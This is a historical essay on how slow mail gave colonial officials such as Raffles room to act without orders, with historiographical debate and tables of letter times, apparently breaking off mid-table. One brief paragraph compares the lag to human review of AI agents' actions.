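# Communication lag and the discretion of colonial men on the spot

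## Governing by letter: the men on the spot and their superiors

Before the telegraph, European governments ran their overseas possessions by letter. The voyage from London to Bombay round the Cape averaged 117 days, according to Qatar Digital Library's *London to Basra in Twenty-Two Days*. An official, officer or company servant overseas often had to decide before he could consult anyone at home. Historians of empire call him the man on the spot. Many such men started wars or took territory without orders from any minister, and their governments, which learned of it months later, often kept the land. Historians still dispute how much of this expansion was caused by slow letters.

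In Singapore, for example, Sir Stamford Raffles, an official of the English East India Company, signed an agreement with a Malay chief on 30 January 1819 that let the Company open a trading post on the island. A fuller treaty followed on 6 February. The Dutch held that Singapore belonged to a sultan who was their vassal. Raffles's superior in Calcutta was the Marquess of Hastings, governor-general of the Company's Indian territories. On 20 February Hastings wrote to the Company's governor at Penang, further up the Malay coast, that Raffles was to drop any attempt to found a post in those waters "if the Post has not yet been obtained". By then the British flag had been up for three weeks. *The First Contest for Singapore, 1819-1824* (Marks, 1959) recounts that Hastings's government later told the Dutch that its order had come too late, and that it stayed on the island.

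Hastings included the "if" so that the order would lapse if Raffles had already acted.

### Who answered to whom

Governors ruled single colonies, while governors-general ruled large territories or groups of colonies, usually with lesser governors under them. Generals and naval captains commanded the forces nearby, and consuls looked after trade and fellow subjects in foreign ports. Company servants, the employees of chartered trading companies, could rise from clerk to governor. Raffles joined the East India Company as a clerk at fourteen and was governing Java at about thirty, according to BiblioAsia's *Raffles and the Founding of Singapore* (2012). All these men could, in practice, commit a distant government by using troops or signing agreements.

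The Company's chain of command was the most complicated. Its shareholders elected twenty-four directors, who sat at East India House in London. From 1784 the Board of Control, a government body whose president had cabinet rank, had to approve the directors' political dispatches before they went out. The dispatches went to the governor-general in Calcutta, who was in charge of smaller governments such as Penang, on the Strait of Malacca, and Bencoolen, a pepper station on the far side of Sumatra. Raffles was lieutenant-governor of Bencoolen, so Hastings, as governor-general, was his superior. But Hastings was also a man on the spot who answered to London, and he sent Raffles out without waiting for London's consent.

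The governor of a British Crown colony, such as the Cape, reported to the Colonial Office, which was headed by the secretary of state for war and the colonies until 1854 and by a separate colonial secretary after that. Consuls wrote to the Foreign Office and naval commanders to the Admiralty, so a governor, a consul and a naval commander on the same stretch of coast might report to three different ministers. In France the navy ministry ran most colonies until a ministry of colonies took them over in 1894. Russian governors-general on the Asian frontier often commanded the troops in addition to running the province. They answered to the war ministry and the tsar, while the foreign ministry dealt with the diplomatic consequences. American generals on the frontier answered to the secretary of war and the president.

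The Dutch system was much simpler. The constitution gave the king sole authority over the colonies, and a single line of authority ran from him to the governor-general at Batavia, in Java. But when Baron van der Capellen, about to leave for that post, promised never to forget that he had a king above him, William I replied that "at a distance of four thousand leagues, it is difficult to exercise control".

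### Principals and agents

Economists and political scientists describe this as a principal delegating a task to an agent, who has some freedom in carrying it out and better local information. The political scientist Nicholas Anderson applies these terms to empires in *Inadvertent Expansion*, a study of territory that great powers have taken since 1816. He names two conditions that must both hold before delegation goes wrong.

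Information asymmetry arises when an agent knows things that the principal does not know and cannot easily find out. Raffles's treaty rested on the claim that a prince named Hussein was the rightful sultan of Johore, the state to which Singapore belonged, though in 1813 Raffles himself had recognized Hussein's younger brother as sultan. Hastings, in Calcutta, had little to go on except Raffles's account. He told a minister in London that he thought his case against the Dutch was correct, but with a reservation for "particulars which Sir S. Raffles may have neglected to state".

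The other condition is diverging preferences, meaning that the agent and the principal want different things. Lord Castlereagh, the foreign secretary, wanted a prosperous Netherlands as a barrier against France, and largely for that reason Britain had agreed in 1814 to hand back most of the Dutch colonies. Raffles saw Dutch officials closing the islands to British trade and thought the treaty a blunder. Both views were defensible, and *Inadvertent Expansion* calls them the view from the capital and the view from the frontier. A minister has to weigh a remote coast against every other interest of the state, whereas for the governor on that coast the threat or opportunity is close and urgent. Money also divided them. Long (1995) notes in *The Man on the spot* that policy at home was often against new territory because of the expense.

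Trouble arises only when an agent both knows more than his principal and wants something different. An agent who shares his principal's aims will use his extra knowledge as the principal would wish, and a principal who can see everything can stop an agent whose aims differ. Slow letters mostly widen the gap in knowledge. They keep the principal ignorant for longer and delay his corrections, but they do not by themselves make a governor want a war.

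The agent can use the interval to present a fait accompli, an act completed before others can prevent it, leaving them to accept it or face the consequences of undoing it. In January 1819 the question was whether Britain should risk a quarrel with the Dutch to take Singapore, but by March it was whether Britain should withdraw. People answer the second question differently, because the work of taking the place is already done and withdrawal looks like weakness. Hastings's government told the Dutch that it now had obligations to the Malay chiefs who had signed, and that it would lose standing in the region if it abandoned them. Hastings was blunter in private, writing that the argument over rights would take many months and "In the mean time, we are in possession."

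### Selection, punishment and monitoring

Distance made it harder for superiors to choose obedient agents, punish disobedient ones, or watch their agents closely enough to intervene.

The first obstacle to choosing good officials was a shortage of candidates, since empires had many posts to fill and few able men wanted the remote ones. The Company sent Raffles, who had recently ruled Java and resented its return to the Dutch, to Bencoolen, a decrepit post that ran at a loss. The directors also told him to report on events in the archipelago and to check Dutch influence where it went beyond its proper bounds, an instruction he was very keen to read broadly. More careful appointments would not have removed the problem of control, because a governor who could not get an answer for most of a year needed initiative, and initiative made him harder to restrain.

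Punishment was slow and uncertain. In 1818 Calcutta repudiated Raffles over Padang, the Lampong districts and Palembang, three places in Sumatra where he had challenged the Dutch, but he kept his post. He then sailed to Calcutta, won Hastings over, and left with the commission that took him to Singapore. In January 1819, while Raffles was at Penang preparing to sail south, Castlereagh was assuring the Dutch ambassador in London that Raffles had overstepped his limits. A reprimand is a weak deterrent if the official keeps his job and still gets his next commission. By the time London could impose a heavier punishment, the results of the act were visible, and an official whose conquest had turned out well had defenders. *Inadvertent Expansion* treats this political protection as the main reason the threat of punishment failed.

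Monitoring requires news that travels faster than the agent acts, preferably from somebody other than the agent. The government in Calcutta had another source in Colonel Bannerman, the governor of Penang, who was six days' sail from Singapore in a good monsoon and opposed the whole venture. But Hastings, the governor-general, had put everything beyond the Strait of Malacca under Raffles's control, and Bannerman had an interest in the matter because a new port would threaten Penang's trade. Hastings censured Bannerman when he refused to reinforce the new settlement and advised its commander that he could honourably withdraw before a larger Dutch force. When the Dutch charged that Raffles had dethroned a lawful prince, Hastings wrote to Raffles asking for a report. The letter is in a file of August 1819 in the National Archives of India.

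Faster post would not have solved all of these problems. An agent who supplies the facts can shape his superiors' decision however fast letters travel, and he can also ignore an order that arrives on time. Thomas Robert Bugeaud, a French general in Algeria, recommended burning instructions to avoid the temptation to read them.

### Four questions for every case

Stories of headstrong governors are easy to tell and hard to compare. Four questions, put to each case in turn, make comparison possible.

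1. **What did the orders say?** Some men broke a clear prohibition. Others had orders that covered what they did, or orders so loose that almost anything would fit.
2. **Could a countermanding order have arrived in time?** The test is whether a reply to the first warning that reached his superiors could have got back to the man before he acted.
3. **Is there evidence that he would have obeyed it?** If he would have ignored it, the slowness of the post explains little.
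4. **What happened afterwards to the gain and to the man?** The answer was also a lesson for the next governor, who could see what disobedience cost.

It is unclear whether Raffles disobeyed his orders in founding Singapore. On 28 November 1818 Hastings's government told him to secure a station commanding the southern entrance to the Strait of Malacca, preferably at Riau, but to keep away from Riau if the Dutch were already there. A supplement of 5 December allowed him to approach Johore instead, with caution, because the Dutch might claim authority over it and Hastings did not want to raise that question with them. At Penang Raffles heard that the Dutch had taken both places, though the report was wrong about Johore. He went on regardless, and Marks concludes that he defied the supplement. Blagden, in *The Foundation of the Settlement*, an essay for the port's centenary, argues more forgivingly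 that the Dutch would have protested against a British station anywhere in the area, so Raffles could not both find a port and avoid a dispute. Both points seem right. Hastings had issued an aim and a prohibition that conflicted, and he left a man with strong views to decide which to follow.

Whether a man on the spot acted without orders also depends on whose orders are meant. *Inadvertent Expansion* correctly cites Singapore as a place taken without prior authorization from London, but Calcutta had commissioned the search. According to Bastin (2014), in *Raffles and Hastings*, accounts of Raffles's genius frequently overlook the governor-general's part in the founding.

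London was too far away to intervene in time. Reports of the new settlement reached it in mid-August 1819, more than six months after the first agreement. Calcutta could nearly have done so. Bannerman's government wrote to Hastings on 30 December 1818 about the Dutch advance, and Raffles's passage from Calcutta to Penang had taken about three weeks. At that pace each way, an immediate reply would have reached Penang around 10 February, four days after the treaty and three weeks after Raffles had left.

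The evidence is mixed on whether Raffles would have obeyed an order to stop. BiblioAsia describes him slipping out of Penang at dead of night, his ships ready, while Bannerman was trying to detain him. But he had spent months of 1818 winning Hastings's consent, which a man indifferent to authority would not have bothered to do. A flat order from Hastings, delivered at Penang in early January, might well have stopped him, though another hedged one probably would not have.

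George Canning, president of the Board of Control, ordered Calcutta to disavow whatever Raffles had done beyond his legal powers, but put off a decision on Singapore itself until he knew more. The town grew while the governments corresponded. Raffles claimed, in a letter quoted in BiblioAsia's *Raffles' Letters of Intrigue*, that its population had risen from some 200 to more than 10,000 by April 1820. He was an interested witness, but ships and settlers were certainly arriving, and each new report made withdrawal look more wasteful. The Anglo-Dutch treaty of March 1824 left Singapore to Britain. Raffles himself did less well. *Raffles' Political Manoeuvres* (Abdul Rahman, 2016) records that he sought the governorship of Penang after Bannerman's death but lost it to Bannerman's son-in-law, and that he resigned from the Company in 1822 in poor health.

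### What each kind of evidence can show

Measured letter times help answer the second question but hardly help with the others. They can show that a countermand from home could not have arrived in time, but not whether anyone there would have sent one.

Instructions and statutes record what superiors were willing to put on paper, which may be less than they wanted. Raffles wrote that Hastings's last words to him had been a promise of support. If he was right, that promise, which no official orders would contain, may have mattered more to him than the supplement of 5 December.

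Archival case histories are the best evidence of motive and the order of events, but much of the record comes from the man whose conduct is in question. Marks found that Raffles's many published letters about Singapore dwell on its prospects and on Dutch wickedness but do not make clear exactly what he had done. Historians have also written far more about conquests that lasted than about those a government quietly gave back.

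The same gap affects pooled data on great-power expansion. Unlike a single case, such data can show whether unauthorized conquest became rarer as the telegraph spread. But *Inadvertent Expansion* concedes that conquests the capital rejected tend to be missing from the histories researchers use to compile their lists. A count of acquisitions is therefore poor evidence of how often governors tried and failed.

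Formal models show what a principal and an agent would do given certain aims and knowledge. They can help identify bad inferences, such as the inference that a principal who tolerates disobedience must be weak. He may prefer to let his agents take risks so that he can keep the gains from those that succeed. Historians need archival evidence to tell whether any colonial secretary reasoned this way.

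The most recent evidence concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through many actions with little or no human approval of each one. Their messages arrive at once, but there is still a delay because the agents act faster than people can read and judge those messages. Researchers can log an agent's actions and run the same situation again, which is impossible with Raffles. The two cases are similar in timing, but the similarity may not extend to motive, since Raffles had a career to repair and a grievance against the Dutch.

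## How historians explain expansion that nobody at home ordered

Historians can explain the founding of Singapore as the work of one determined official, Raffles, or as a step that Britain's trade with China would have led somebody to take sooner or later. The first explanation is called peripheral because it places the causes of expansion in events and people overseas, and the second is called metropolitan because it places them in the economy, politics or strategy of the imperial country. Slow letters explain an annexation only if the government would have stopped the governor had it heard in time, and historians disagree about whether governments wanted to stop their governors.

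### Disorder across the border

John Galbraith, a historian at the University of California, gave the peripheral explanation its best-known form in *The “Turbulent Frontier” as a Factor in British Expansion* (1960). He began with the contradiction between the Empire's continued growth and British attitudes towards it. For most of the nineteenth century, businessmen had a growing influence on imperial policy. Richard Cobden, the free-trade campaigner, and others like him thought the Empire an expensive relic. Few people wanted to give up the colonies, but the colonies had to pay their own way.

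Galbraith attributes expansion to the governor's duties. London expected him to spend little and keep order, but raids, civil wars and quarrels over trade beyond the border kept spilling into the colony. He could guard the border indefinitely, which was expensive, or push it forward and pacify the people on the other side, which looked like a one-time expense. If he advanced, the colony acquired a new border and new neighbours, and his successor faced the same choice when disorder next broke out. Long, whose volume of essays illustrates the thesis, holds that the man on the spot sometimes mattered more than official policy.

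Slow letters affect only the step in this chain where the governor decides alone because an answer would take months. Even with a telegraph, London would still have been thrifty and the border disorderly.

Galbraith took his examples from India, Malaya and South Africa. For India, he contrasted Parliament's 1784 declaration against wars of conquest with the campaigns of the Marquess Wellesley, who became governor-general in 1798. The Malayan and South African examples are more useful here because only one of the two governors had a telegraph.

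In the early 1870s rival groups of Chinese miners were fighting over the tin of Larut, a district of the Malay state of Perak near Penang. On 20 September 1873 the colonial secretary, Lord Kimberley, asked Sir Andrew Clarke, the new governor at Singapore, to report on the Malay states and consider whether a British officer should live in any of them. In January 1874 Clarke signed an agreement placing such an officer, called a Resident, at the court of Perak. He did not ask London first, although the telegraph had reached Singapore in 1871. London could have refused if he had asked, but nobody knows whether he would have obeyed. The government accepted what he had done, and Clarke went on to join the viceroy's council in India. *Inadvertent Expansion* lists western Malaya among the places that Britain took without authority from the capital.

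Clarke's successor, Sir William Jervois, decided that British officers should govern Perak in the sultan's name. He wrote to London about Perak on 16 October 1875, and on 2 November men there killed the Resident, J. W. W. Birch. By the time the colonial secretary, now Lord Carnarvon, wrote to Jervois on 10 December, a small war had begun. Jervois's colony could hardly have paid for a large war, since its whole revenue in 1876 was about 1.58 million dollars, three-fifths of it from excise duties.

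Xhosa forces invaded the Cape Colony in December 1834, and in May 1835 the governor, Sir Benjamin D'Urban, annexed Xhosa land beyond the frontier without an order from London. Letters between London and the Cape took more than two months each way, so a reply to the first news of the war could hardly have reached him before he acted. On 19 June he wrote to Lord Aberdeen to justify the annexation, unaware that Aberdeen had left the Colonial Office in April. Aberdeen's successor, Lord Glenelg, answered on 26 December and told D'Urban to prepare to give the land up. D'Urban protested but complied, and later lost his post.

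In 1848 another governor, Sir Harry Smith, annexed the country between the Orange and Vaal rivers, and Britain withdrew from it six years later. Ministers in London were therefore serious about saving money, since they twice gave up land that governors had taken. But they acted too late to prevent either annexation.

### Control without annexation

Seven years before Galbraith wrote, Gallagher and Robinson had denied in *The Imperialism of Free Trade* (1953) that there was any contradiction between Britain's supposed indifference to empire in the mid-nineteenth century and its expansion. Historians had described the period that way, yet Britain took seven territories in the ten years from 1841, including Hong Kong, New Zealand, Sind and the Punjab. In 1865 a parliamentary committee recommended giving up all but one of the West African settlements, which were growing at the time.

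Gallagher and Robinson thought historians were wrong to count only the territory coloured red on the map. Britain also had an informal empire of countries it influenced through treaties, loans, trade and the navy without governing them. By 1880, no more than a sixth of the credit Britain had accumulated abroad was in its formal colonies. Throughout the century, ministers wanted to secure British trade and strategic interests. They preferred influence to rule because it was cheaper, and they annexed when influence failed. Gallagher and Robinson summed up the policy as "trade with informal control if possible; trade with rule when necessary".

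Galbraith could point to Smith's failure on the Orange River as a case of a governor who advanced and a government that pulled back to save money. But Gallagher and Robinson had already argued that Britain kept control of the region by other means after it withdrew. The Boer republics, founded by Dutch-speaking settlers who had left the Cape, depended on British ports, and Britain repeatedly blocked their way to the Indian Ocean.

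The argument explains well why governments kept so much of what their agents took. It is weaker on why a particular advance happened when it did, since London's aim could stay constant while a governor acted months before anyone there would have chosen to. It is also hard to refute, because any annexation can be put down to the failure of informal control and any lack of annexation to its success.

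Gallagher and Robinson also recognized causes overseas. Informal control needed local rulers able and willing to cooperate, and the pressure of European trade and lending often weakened those rulers. In Egypt foreign loans wrecked the state's finances, and the financial control that Britain and France then imposed provoked a revolt. In 1882 Britain sent an army to restore a friendly government and then leave. But the campaign destroyed what remained of the Egyptian government's authority. Gladstone, the prime minister, said, "We have done our Egyptian business and we are an Egyptian government," and the British stayed in Egypt.

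Robinson developed this point in a 1972 essay on the non-European foundations of European imperialism. He argued that Europeans could rule or influence large populations cheaply only through local collaborators such as princes, merchants and landlords. European control therefore depended heavily on what these collaborators could deliver without losing their own followers. When these arrangements broke down, Europeans had to choose between leaving and taking over. In Robinson's account, a governor is often reacting to a collapse that he neither planned nor understood, and faster mail from London would not have prevented it.

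### Subimperialism and bridgeheads

In *Economics and Empire* (1973), D. K. Fieldhouse also placed the decisive events overseas. He argued that traders and investors met obstacles all over the world, but most of these never led to annexation. Governments stepped in when an economic quarrel turned into a local political crisis, such as the fall of a ruler or a clash with a rival power.

Fieldhouse also wrote about what *Inadvertent Expansion* calls, after him, "colonial sub-imperialism", meaning expansion that a colony or subordinate government pursues for its own ends. The idea goes back to Gallagher and Robinson, who remarked that Britain could loosen its hold on the settler colonies while still using them as agents of further expansion. Fieldhouse emphasised the colonies' own purposes. A colony might want its neighbour's land, labour or harbours when London wanted none of them.

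A subimperial government was much harder to restrain than a single headstrong governor. London could recall a governor, but his successor would face the same settlers and newspapers, and perhaps the same elected assembly. British India, the largest example, had its own revenue and a huge army of Indian soldiers, and its influence reached from Aden (annexed to Bombay in 1839) to Singapore. Slow letters helped such governments expand, but they could have expanded without them.

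John Darwin combined the peripheral and metropolitan explanations with the idea of a bridgehead, a foothold of trade, settlement, religion or rule overseas. In *Victorian Origins* he describes how men on the spot used money, men, credit or force from Britain to raise more locally. If they did well, the bridgehead grew and attracted more support at home, so they worked hard to win over the press and keep a friendly lobby in London. Cecil Rhodes, the mining magnate who extended British rule north from the Cape, was the most skilled at this after 1880.

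In Darwin's account, distance let the men on the spot act first, but it also made them depend on allies in London to defend what they had done. Raffles courted Hastings in Calcutta for the same reason. Ministers, Darwin argues, tolerated expansion more in some places than in others because they avoided confronting strong powers, and those scheming for expansion looked first to regions where they expected little resistance. He concludes that Victorian Britain built its empire "by default not from design". Because his model includes so many causes and gives none a fixed weight, almost any annexation can be made to fit it.

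### Money in London

J. A. Hobson, an English liberal journalist, published the classic metropolitan explanation, *Imperialism: A Study*, in 1902. He argued that income in Britain was so unequal that the rich saved more than they could invest profitably at home, so they sent the surplus abroad and then wanted the state to protect it. He wrote that a man on the spot, such as a frontier soldier, missionary or trader, might begin an advance, but that financiers decided whether it went further.

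Later critics found that much British capital went to countries that Britain never annexed, which counts against Hobson's argument. P. J. Cain and A. G. Hopkins rebuilt the financial argument to allow for this. Hopkins (1988), in *British Imperialism*, begins with the slow spread of industry in Britain. Historians had treated nineteenth-century expansion as a product of the factories of the Midlands and the north. Hopkins looked instead to the City of London and the services around it, such as banking, insurance and commerce. The men who ran them had socially acceptable wealth and moved in the same circles as ministers. He and Cain called the arrangement gentlemanly capitalism. Financiers and officials already agreed on what counted as good government and sound money, so they had no need to conspire.

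Hopkins argues that in Africa Britain fought hardest for its large financial commitments in Egypt and South Africa, while older manufacturing interests shaped its claims across the tropics. He thinks Gallagher and Robinson were wrong to treat events on the frontier as the main cause of imperial expansion. Frontier crises were common, but he considers most of them "symptoms, not causes" of imperialism. By this reasoning, a historian who studies only a governor's last three months would miss the earlier causes.

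Andrew Porter replied to Cain and Hopkins in *"Gentlemanly Capitalism" and Empire* (1990). He found their category of gentlemanly capitalism too loose, and he was not persuaded that they had shown how the City's wishes became government policy. This problem is especially serious for unauthorized annexations, because a banker's friendship with a minister cannot explain an act the minister did not know about, though it may well explain why the minister kept the territory afterwards. Hopkins himself does not settle the local causes of expansion, and suggests more research into how outside pressures caused crises overseas.

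### A convenient excuse

If ministers wanted British supremacy but disliked answering for its cost, a disobedient governor was useful to them. They could keep the territory he conquered, tell Parliament they had never ordered the war, and let him take the criticism.

Gallagher and Robinson warn against taking ministers' complaints about expansion at face value, because the complaints expressed a preference for cheaper methods. In 1888 Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, refused to help the missions in Nyasaland, in south-east Africa, because doing so would mean "tremendous sacrifices for a very doubtful gain". Three years later his government declared a protectorate there.

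The strong version of the accusation is that ministers wanted the conquest and hid behind the man who made it. Glenelg's decision counts against this, because a minister who secretly wanted Xhosa land would have had no reason to hand it back. Politicians also talked about unruly agents when they didn't need an excuse. Sir Robert Peel, prime minister in the 1840s, had no motive to excuse the French government, yet he thought it had very little control over its soldiers, sailors and diplomats.

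A milder version is more plausible. Ministers often did not plan a conquest, but they left orders loose, did not press for details and kept what turned out well. Hastings did this over Singapore. Blaming the man on the spot also shielded superiors from their critics. As *The "Turbulent Frontier" as a Factor in British Expansion* notes, Cobden's 1853 pamphlet, *How Wars Are Got Up in India*, attributed a war in Burma to a naval officer who, Cobden alleged, had gone against the governor-general's instructions. Although Cobden hated the war, his account let the governor-general off lightly.

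Private letters are the best way to tell whether a minister who objected to expansion in public was sincere. If he complained about a governor to his colleagues as bitterly as he did in Parliament, he probably meant it.

### Who made the frontier turbulent?

Disorder across a border did not always draw the British in. In 1821 Siam attacked Kedah, whose sultan had ceded the neighbouring island of Penang to the East India Company in return for a yearly payment, but the Company refused to help him. In China the Taiping Rebellion, one of the bloodiest civil wars in history, threatened the government that Britain traded with, and Britain tried to prop up that government without annexing the country. The British also expanded where there was no disorderly border to defend, as in Singapore, where Raffles was trying to outflank the Dutch. Disorder can therefore be only part of the explanation. *Inadvertent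 Expansion* lists a threat from across the border as one motive of men on the spot, along with profit or strategic advantage, promotion, and glory.

A more serious difficulty for Galbraith is that colonists often caused the disorder that their governor then cited. *Borders* (2021) describes how, by the early 1870s, British tea gardens had spread beyond the administered limits of Assam, in north-east India, and people living there attacked territory that the British claimed. The government of India, which had barely supervised the tea companies, then drew an "Inner Line" that its subjects could not cross without a licence, in effect to restrain its own side. In Australia in the 1830s, the Colonial Office reluctantly agreed to a mounted police force to punish Aboriginal people who were trying to drive settlers off their land.

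Glenelg said much the same about the Cape. His dispatch to D'Urban argued that years of mistreatment by colonists and colonial authorities had given the Xhosa ample justification for war. He had read the governor's own case before rejecting it, though D'Urban's supporters thought that Glenelg, a devout man with friends in the missionary movement, had been badly misled. In Perak, too, British trade helped cause the fighting over tin, since merchants in Penang had money in the mines. J. G. Davidson, the Resident whom Clarke appointed in neighbouring Selangor, had to give up his interest in mining concessions there when he took the post.

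Much of the testimony that the frontier was turbulent comes from men who wanted permission to advance or were defending an advance they had already made. Galbraith's notes cite dispatches from Wellesley, Clarke, Jervois, D'Urban and Smith, and replies from London, but no Malay or Xhosa author. Wellesley wrote the earliest of these letters at the Cape on 23 February 1798, on his way to India, so he had formed views on what India needed before he arrived. In 1843 Lord Ellenborough, a later governor-general, justified the recent conquest of Sind by telling Queen Victoria that "the least appearance of weakness or of hesitation" would unite India against the British. Russia's foreign minister, Prince Gorchakov, turned the same argument into a general doctrine in his circular of 1864.

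These letters are still evidence, because raids and civil wars did happen, and a governor could exaggerate a danger that he also believed in. Galbraith's cycle of border, disorder and new border describes many frontiers accurately, but it gets the starting point wrong, or at least leaves it out. Settlers, traders and troops from the governor's own colony had often crossed the border before he arrived.

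### What should change when messages travel fast

Historians can use the spread of the telegraph to test these explanations. If slow letters caused unauthorized expansion, it should have become rarer wherever a cable arrived. The other explanations predict different patterns.

| Explanation | Advances without orders, once messages are fast | Expansion as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Turbulent frontier | Fewer, because London can refuse in time | Slower, unless governors' alarms persuade London |
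| Informal control and local collaborators | Perhaps fewer, but this matters little | Follows foreign rivalry and the collapse of local partners |
| Subimperialism | Continue where a colony has its own troops and money | Follows the colony's ambitions and London's power to restrain them |
| Bridgeheads | Fewer surprises and more lobbying | Depends on who wins the argument in London |
| Gentlemanly capitalism | Perhaps fewer, but this matters little | Follows British investment |
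| Blame avoidance | Continue, because ministers keep their orders vague | Little change |

Britain took most of its African territory after the telegraph cables were in place, which Gallagher and Robinson explain by the growing challenge from France and Germany. Slow letters therefore cannot be the main reason the Empire grew, but they might explain why so many of the earlier conquests surprised London. The share of conquests that nobody in the capital had ordered would be a better test of this than a count of all annexations.

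Darwin points out that steamships and railways arrived along with the telegraph, and that together they made distant colonies more dependent on London for money, markets and men. A governor of the 1880s may have been more obedient because he needed London more, regardless of how quickly it could reach him. *Inadvertent Expansion* adds that cables reached the coasts long before the interior, so an officer a few weeks' march inland could still be out of touch. Even a governor with a cable could act before consulting London, as Clarke, who had one at Singapore, did when he signed his agreement with Perak.

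## How long letters took

Whether an order to stop could have reached a governor in time depends on how fast the mail travelled. In *Shrinking the world*, the maritime historian Yrjö Kaukiainen (2001) measured this for routes across the globe between about 1820 and 1870, using reports of ships arriving at and leaving foreign ports in the London newspaper *Lloyd's List*. Laakso (2007) explains in *Across the Oceans* that Kaukiainen counted the days between a port sending off its list of ships and the newspaper printing it. Her book, a history of business mail, uses the same newspaper, along with postmarks, lists of mail sailings, merchants' letters and the files of the East India Company.

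Kaukiainen's figures are close to the shortest times possible. They give the age of the newest item in each report and leave out how long older news had waited for a ship. In October 1845, for example, *Lloyd's List* printed a report from Hong Kong in which the latest item was 60 days old and the earliest 127. The figures also cover only news travelling to London, and they concern lists of ships, which no minister had to consider or approve.

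Official letters could be much older than the news that came on the same ship. In 1833 the *Hooghley* took 146 days to sail home from Calcutta, and the Company letters on board were between 163 and 274 days old when they arrived. Reports also came in the wrong order. That May, readers of *Lloyd's List* learned from a report of 12 January that a ship aground off the Indian coast might be refloated. Three days later they read an older report, of 3 January, that she was full of water. A minister following a frontier war also had to deal with reports that arrived out of order.

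The measured times are therefore most safely treated as a lower limit on how long letters took. Even where the fastest mail could have delivered a countermand in time, the actual dispatch may have arrived too late.

Laakso quotes these of Kaukiainen's results, in days from each port to London:

| From | 1820 | 1860 | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcutta | 128 | 35 | 93 |
| Bombay | 121 | 25 | 96 |
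| Valparaiso | 109 | 49 | 60 |
| Buenos Aires | 72 | 40 | 32 |
| Barbados | 38 | 20 | 18 |
| New York | 23 | 10 | 13 |

For the Cape, China and Australia she gives voyage lengths, a slightly different measure. Merchant sailing ships of the early 1830s took an average of 72 days to return from the Cape and 82 to reach it. The mail contract of 1863 allowed steamers 38 days. Ships that sailed straight home from Canton in 1832 and 1833 took about 125 days, but in 1859 the fastest mail from nearby Hong Kong reached London in 44 to 56 days. The voyage home from Australia averaged 156 days in the early 1830s. By 1861 mail from Sydney took 51 to 55 days.

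Other empires had similar distances to cover. French mail steamers took 45 to 50 days from Marseilles to Shanghai in 1865, about the same as their British rivals. Spain's route to the Philippines was far slower a generation earlier. A letter that a Manila trading house sent to a London bank in February 1842, on a Spanish merchant ship bound for Cadiz, took 186 days to arrive. The sender evidently knew this route was slow, because he had the original sent through Bombay and only a copy by way of Spain.

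### Winds, steamers and the road through Egypt

When mail went by sail, the wait for a ship could matter as much as the voyage. In 1812, during the war with France, the East India Company sent 57 ships to Asia, but most sailed in convoy, so London had only ten chances that year to send mail. Only one ship left between mid-July and Christmas Eve. A reply from India took a little over fourteen months, and one from China a little over fifteen.

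The monsoons, the seasonal winds of the Indian Ocean and the China Sea, restricted sailings further. Company ships left China between November and March, when the wind favoured them. A letter that left London on 14 February 1832 reached Canton, by way of Madras, on 12 October. The first ship home sailed on 25 October and arrived on 6 March 1833, so the exchange took 386 days.

Mail service to India improved without steamships. After Parliament ended the East India Company's monopoly of the India trade in 1813, private merchants sent out many more ships, in every month of the year. By 1832, a merchant who wrote to Bombay could expect an answer in under 300 days on average. The Company kept its monopoly in China until 1833, and mail there still had to wait for its fleet.

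The first steamer to reach India from England, the *Enterprise*, went round the Cape in 1825. It ran out of coal and took 113 days to reach Bengal, little faster than a good sailing ship. The route through Egypt was quicker. Mail went by sea to Alexandria, by river boat and camel to Suez, and by steamer down the Red Sea to Bombay. Letters from Bombay took 64 days on average by this route in 1838, though the slowest took 100. In 1839 the British Post Office began to send urgent mail overland through France to Marseilles, and by 1841 a letter from London reached Bombay in about 36 days.

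Mail to Calcutta and China became faster in 1845, when the Peninsular and Oriental company (P&O) began monthly steamers to both. The first through mail to Hong Kong took 50 days, about half the usual time. P&O achieved this by joining up steamer routes where sailing ships had carried the mail from India onwards. Laakso points out that this required no new invention.

The Cape was not on the Suez route, and for Australia that route was about as long as the one round Africa. Neither had dependable steam mail until the late 1850s. In 1850 a governor-general in Calcutta could get an answer from London in about three months, while a governor at the Cape still relied on whatever sailing ships called there.

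*Inadvertent Expansion* gives two reply times that fit this pattern. In 1852, when Commodore George Lambert set off a war with Burma, London waited about four months for a reply from there, a little longer than for one from Calcutta, which was closer. In 1850, when the Russian explorer Gennadii Nevelskoi annexed the Amur basin, a reply to a message from St Petersburg took at least five months, so the tsar waited longer to hear from his own Pacific frontier than the British cabinet did to hear from Bengal.

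### The cables

The telegraph reached Asia in stages. At first it saved only a few days, because a telegram might cross Egypt by wire and then go on by steamer. One that left Suez by steamer on 12 June 1864 arrived in Bombay on the 24th.

Land and sea lines through Constantinople and the Persian Gulf connected India to Europe in 1864 and 1865, but they were unreliable. Dependable links came in 1870, when a line across Russia and Persia came into general use and a British company completed a cable from Egypt to Bombay through the Red Sea. By the start of 1871 the line ran on to Singapore, and a cable from there reached Hong Kong during that year. In October 1872 a land line across the Australian continent connected Adelaide and the south-eastern colonies to London. South Africa had no cable until the end of 1879.

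Kaukiainen found that dispatch times fell on average to about a third of their earlier length between 1820 and 1860, and that on most routes this saved more days than the telegraph did later. As the table shows, steamers and better connections had taken 93 days off the lag from Calcutta, which left only 35 for the telegraph to remove. Buenos Aires and Barbados are exceptions, since more than half of the old lag remained there in 1860.

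Contrary to the common view, communication sped up before the telegraph. London could reach Calcutta more than three times as fast in the 1850s as in the 1820s, so a historian who compares unauthorized conquests "before" and "after" the telegraph is treating two very different decades as one period.

The cable saved fewer days than the steamer did, but it did more to help London stop a commander who was willing to obey. In 1860 London still needed at least seventy days to hear from Calcutta and answer, and a general could begin and win a small war in that time. A telegram could bring an answer while troops were still assembling.

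### How often London could answer a governor

With a lag of 128 days each way, a letter and its answer took 256 days, so a governor who served for five years (about 1,826 days) could complete about seven exchanges with London, even if London replied on the day each letter arrived. With a lag of 35 days each way, he could complete about 26. Ministers could write more often, without waiting for the last answer, but they would be giving orders about a situation they had not yet heard about.

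Correspondents completed fewer exchanges than travel times allowed, because ships did not wait for replies. In 1841 the mail from Calcutta reached London on 5 May, a day after the mail for India had left, so the answers had to wait a month. On five occasions in 1859, the homeward steamer left Hong Kong on the day the European mail arrived. Anyone who could not write his answer within hours then waited 11 to 17 days for the next steamer.

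Laakso allows for this by using actual sailing dates. She counts how many times in a year a person could send a letter, receive the answer and write again, always by the first available ship. The last column below converts her results to a five-year term.

| Between Britain and | Days from letter to answer | Exchanges in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Canton, 1832–33 | 386 | fewer than 5 |
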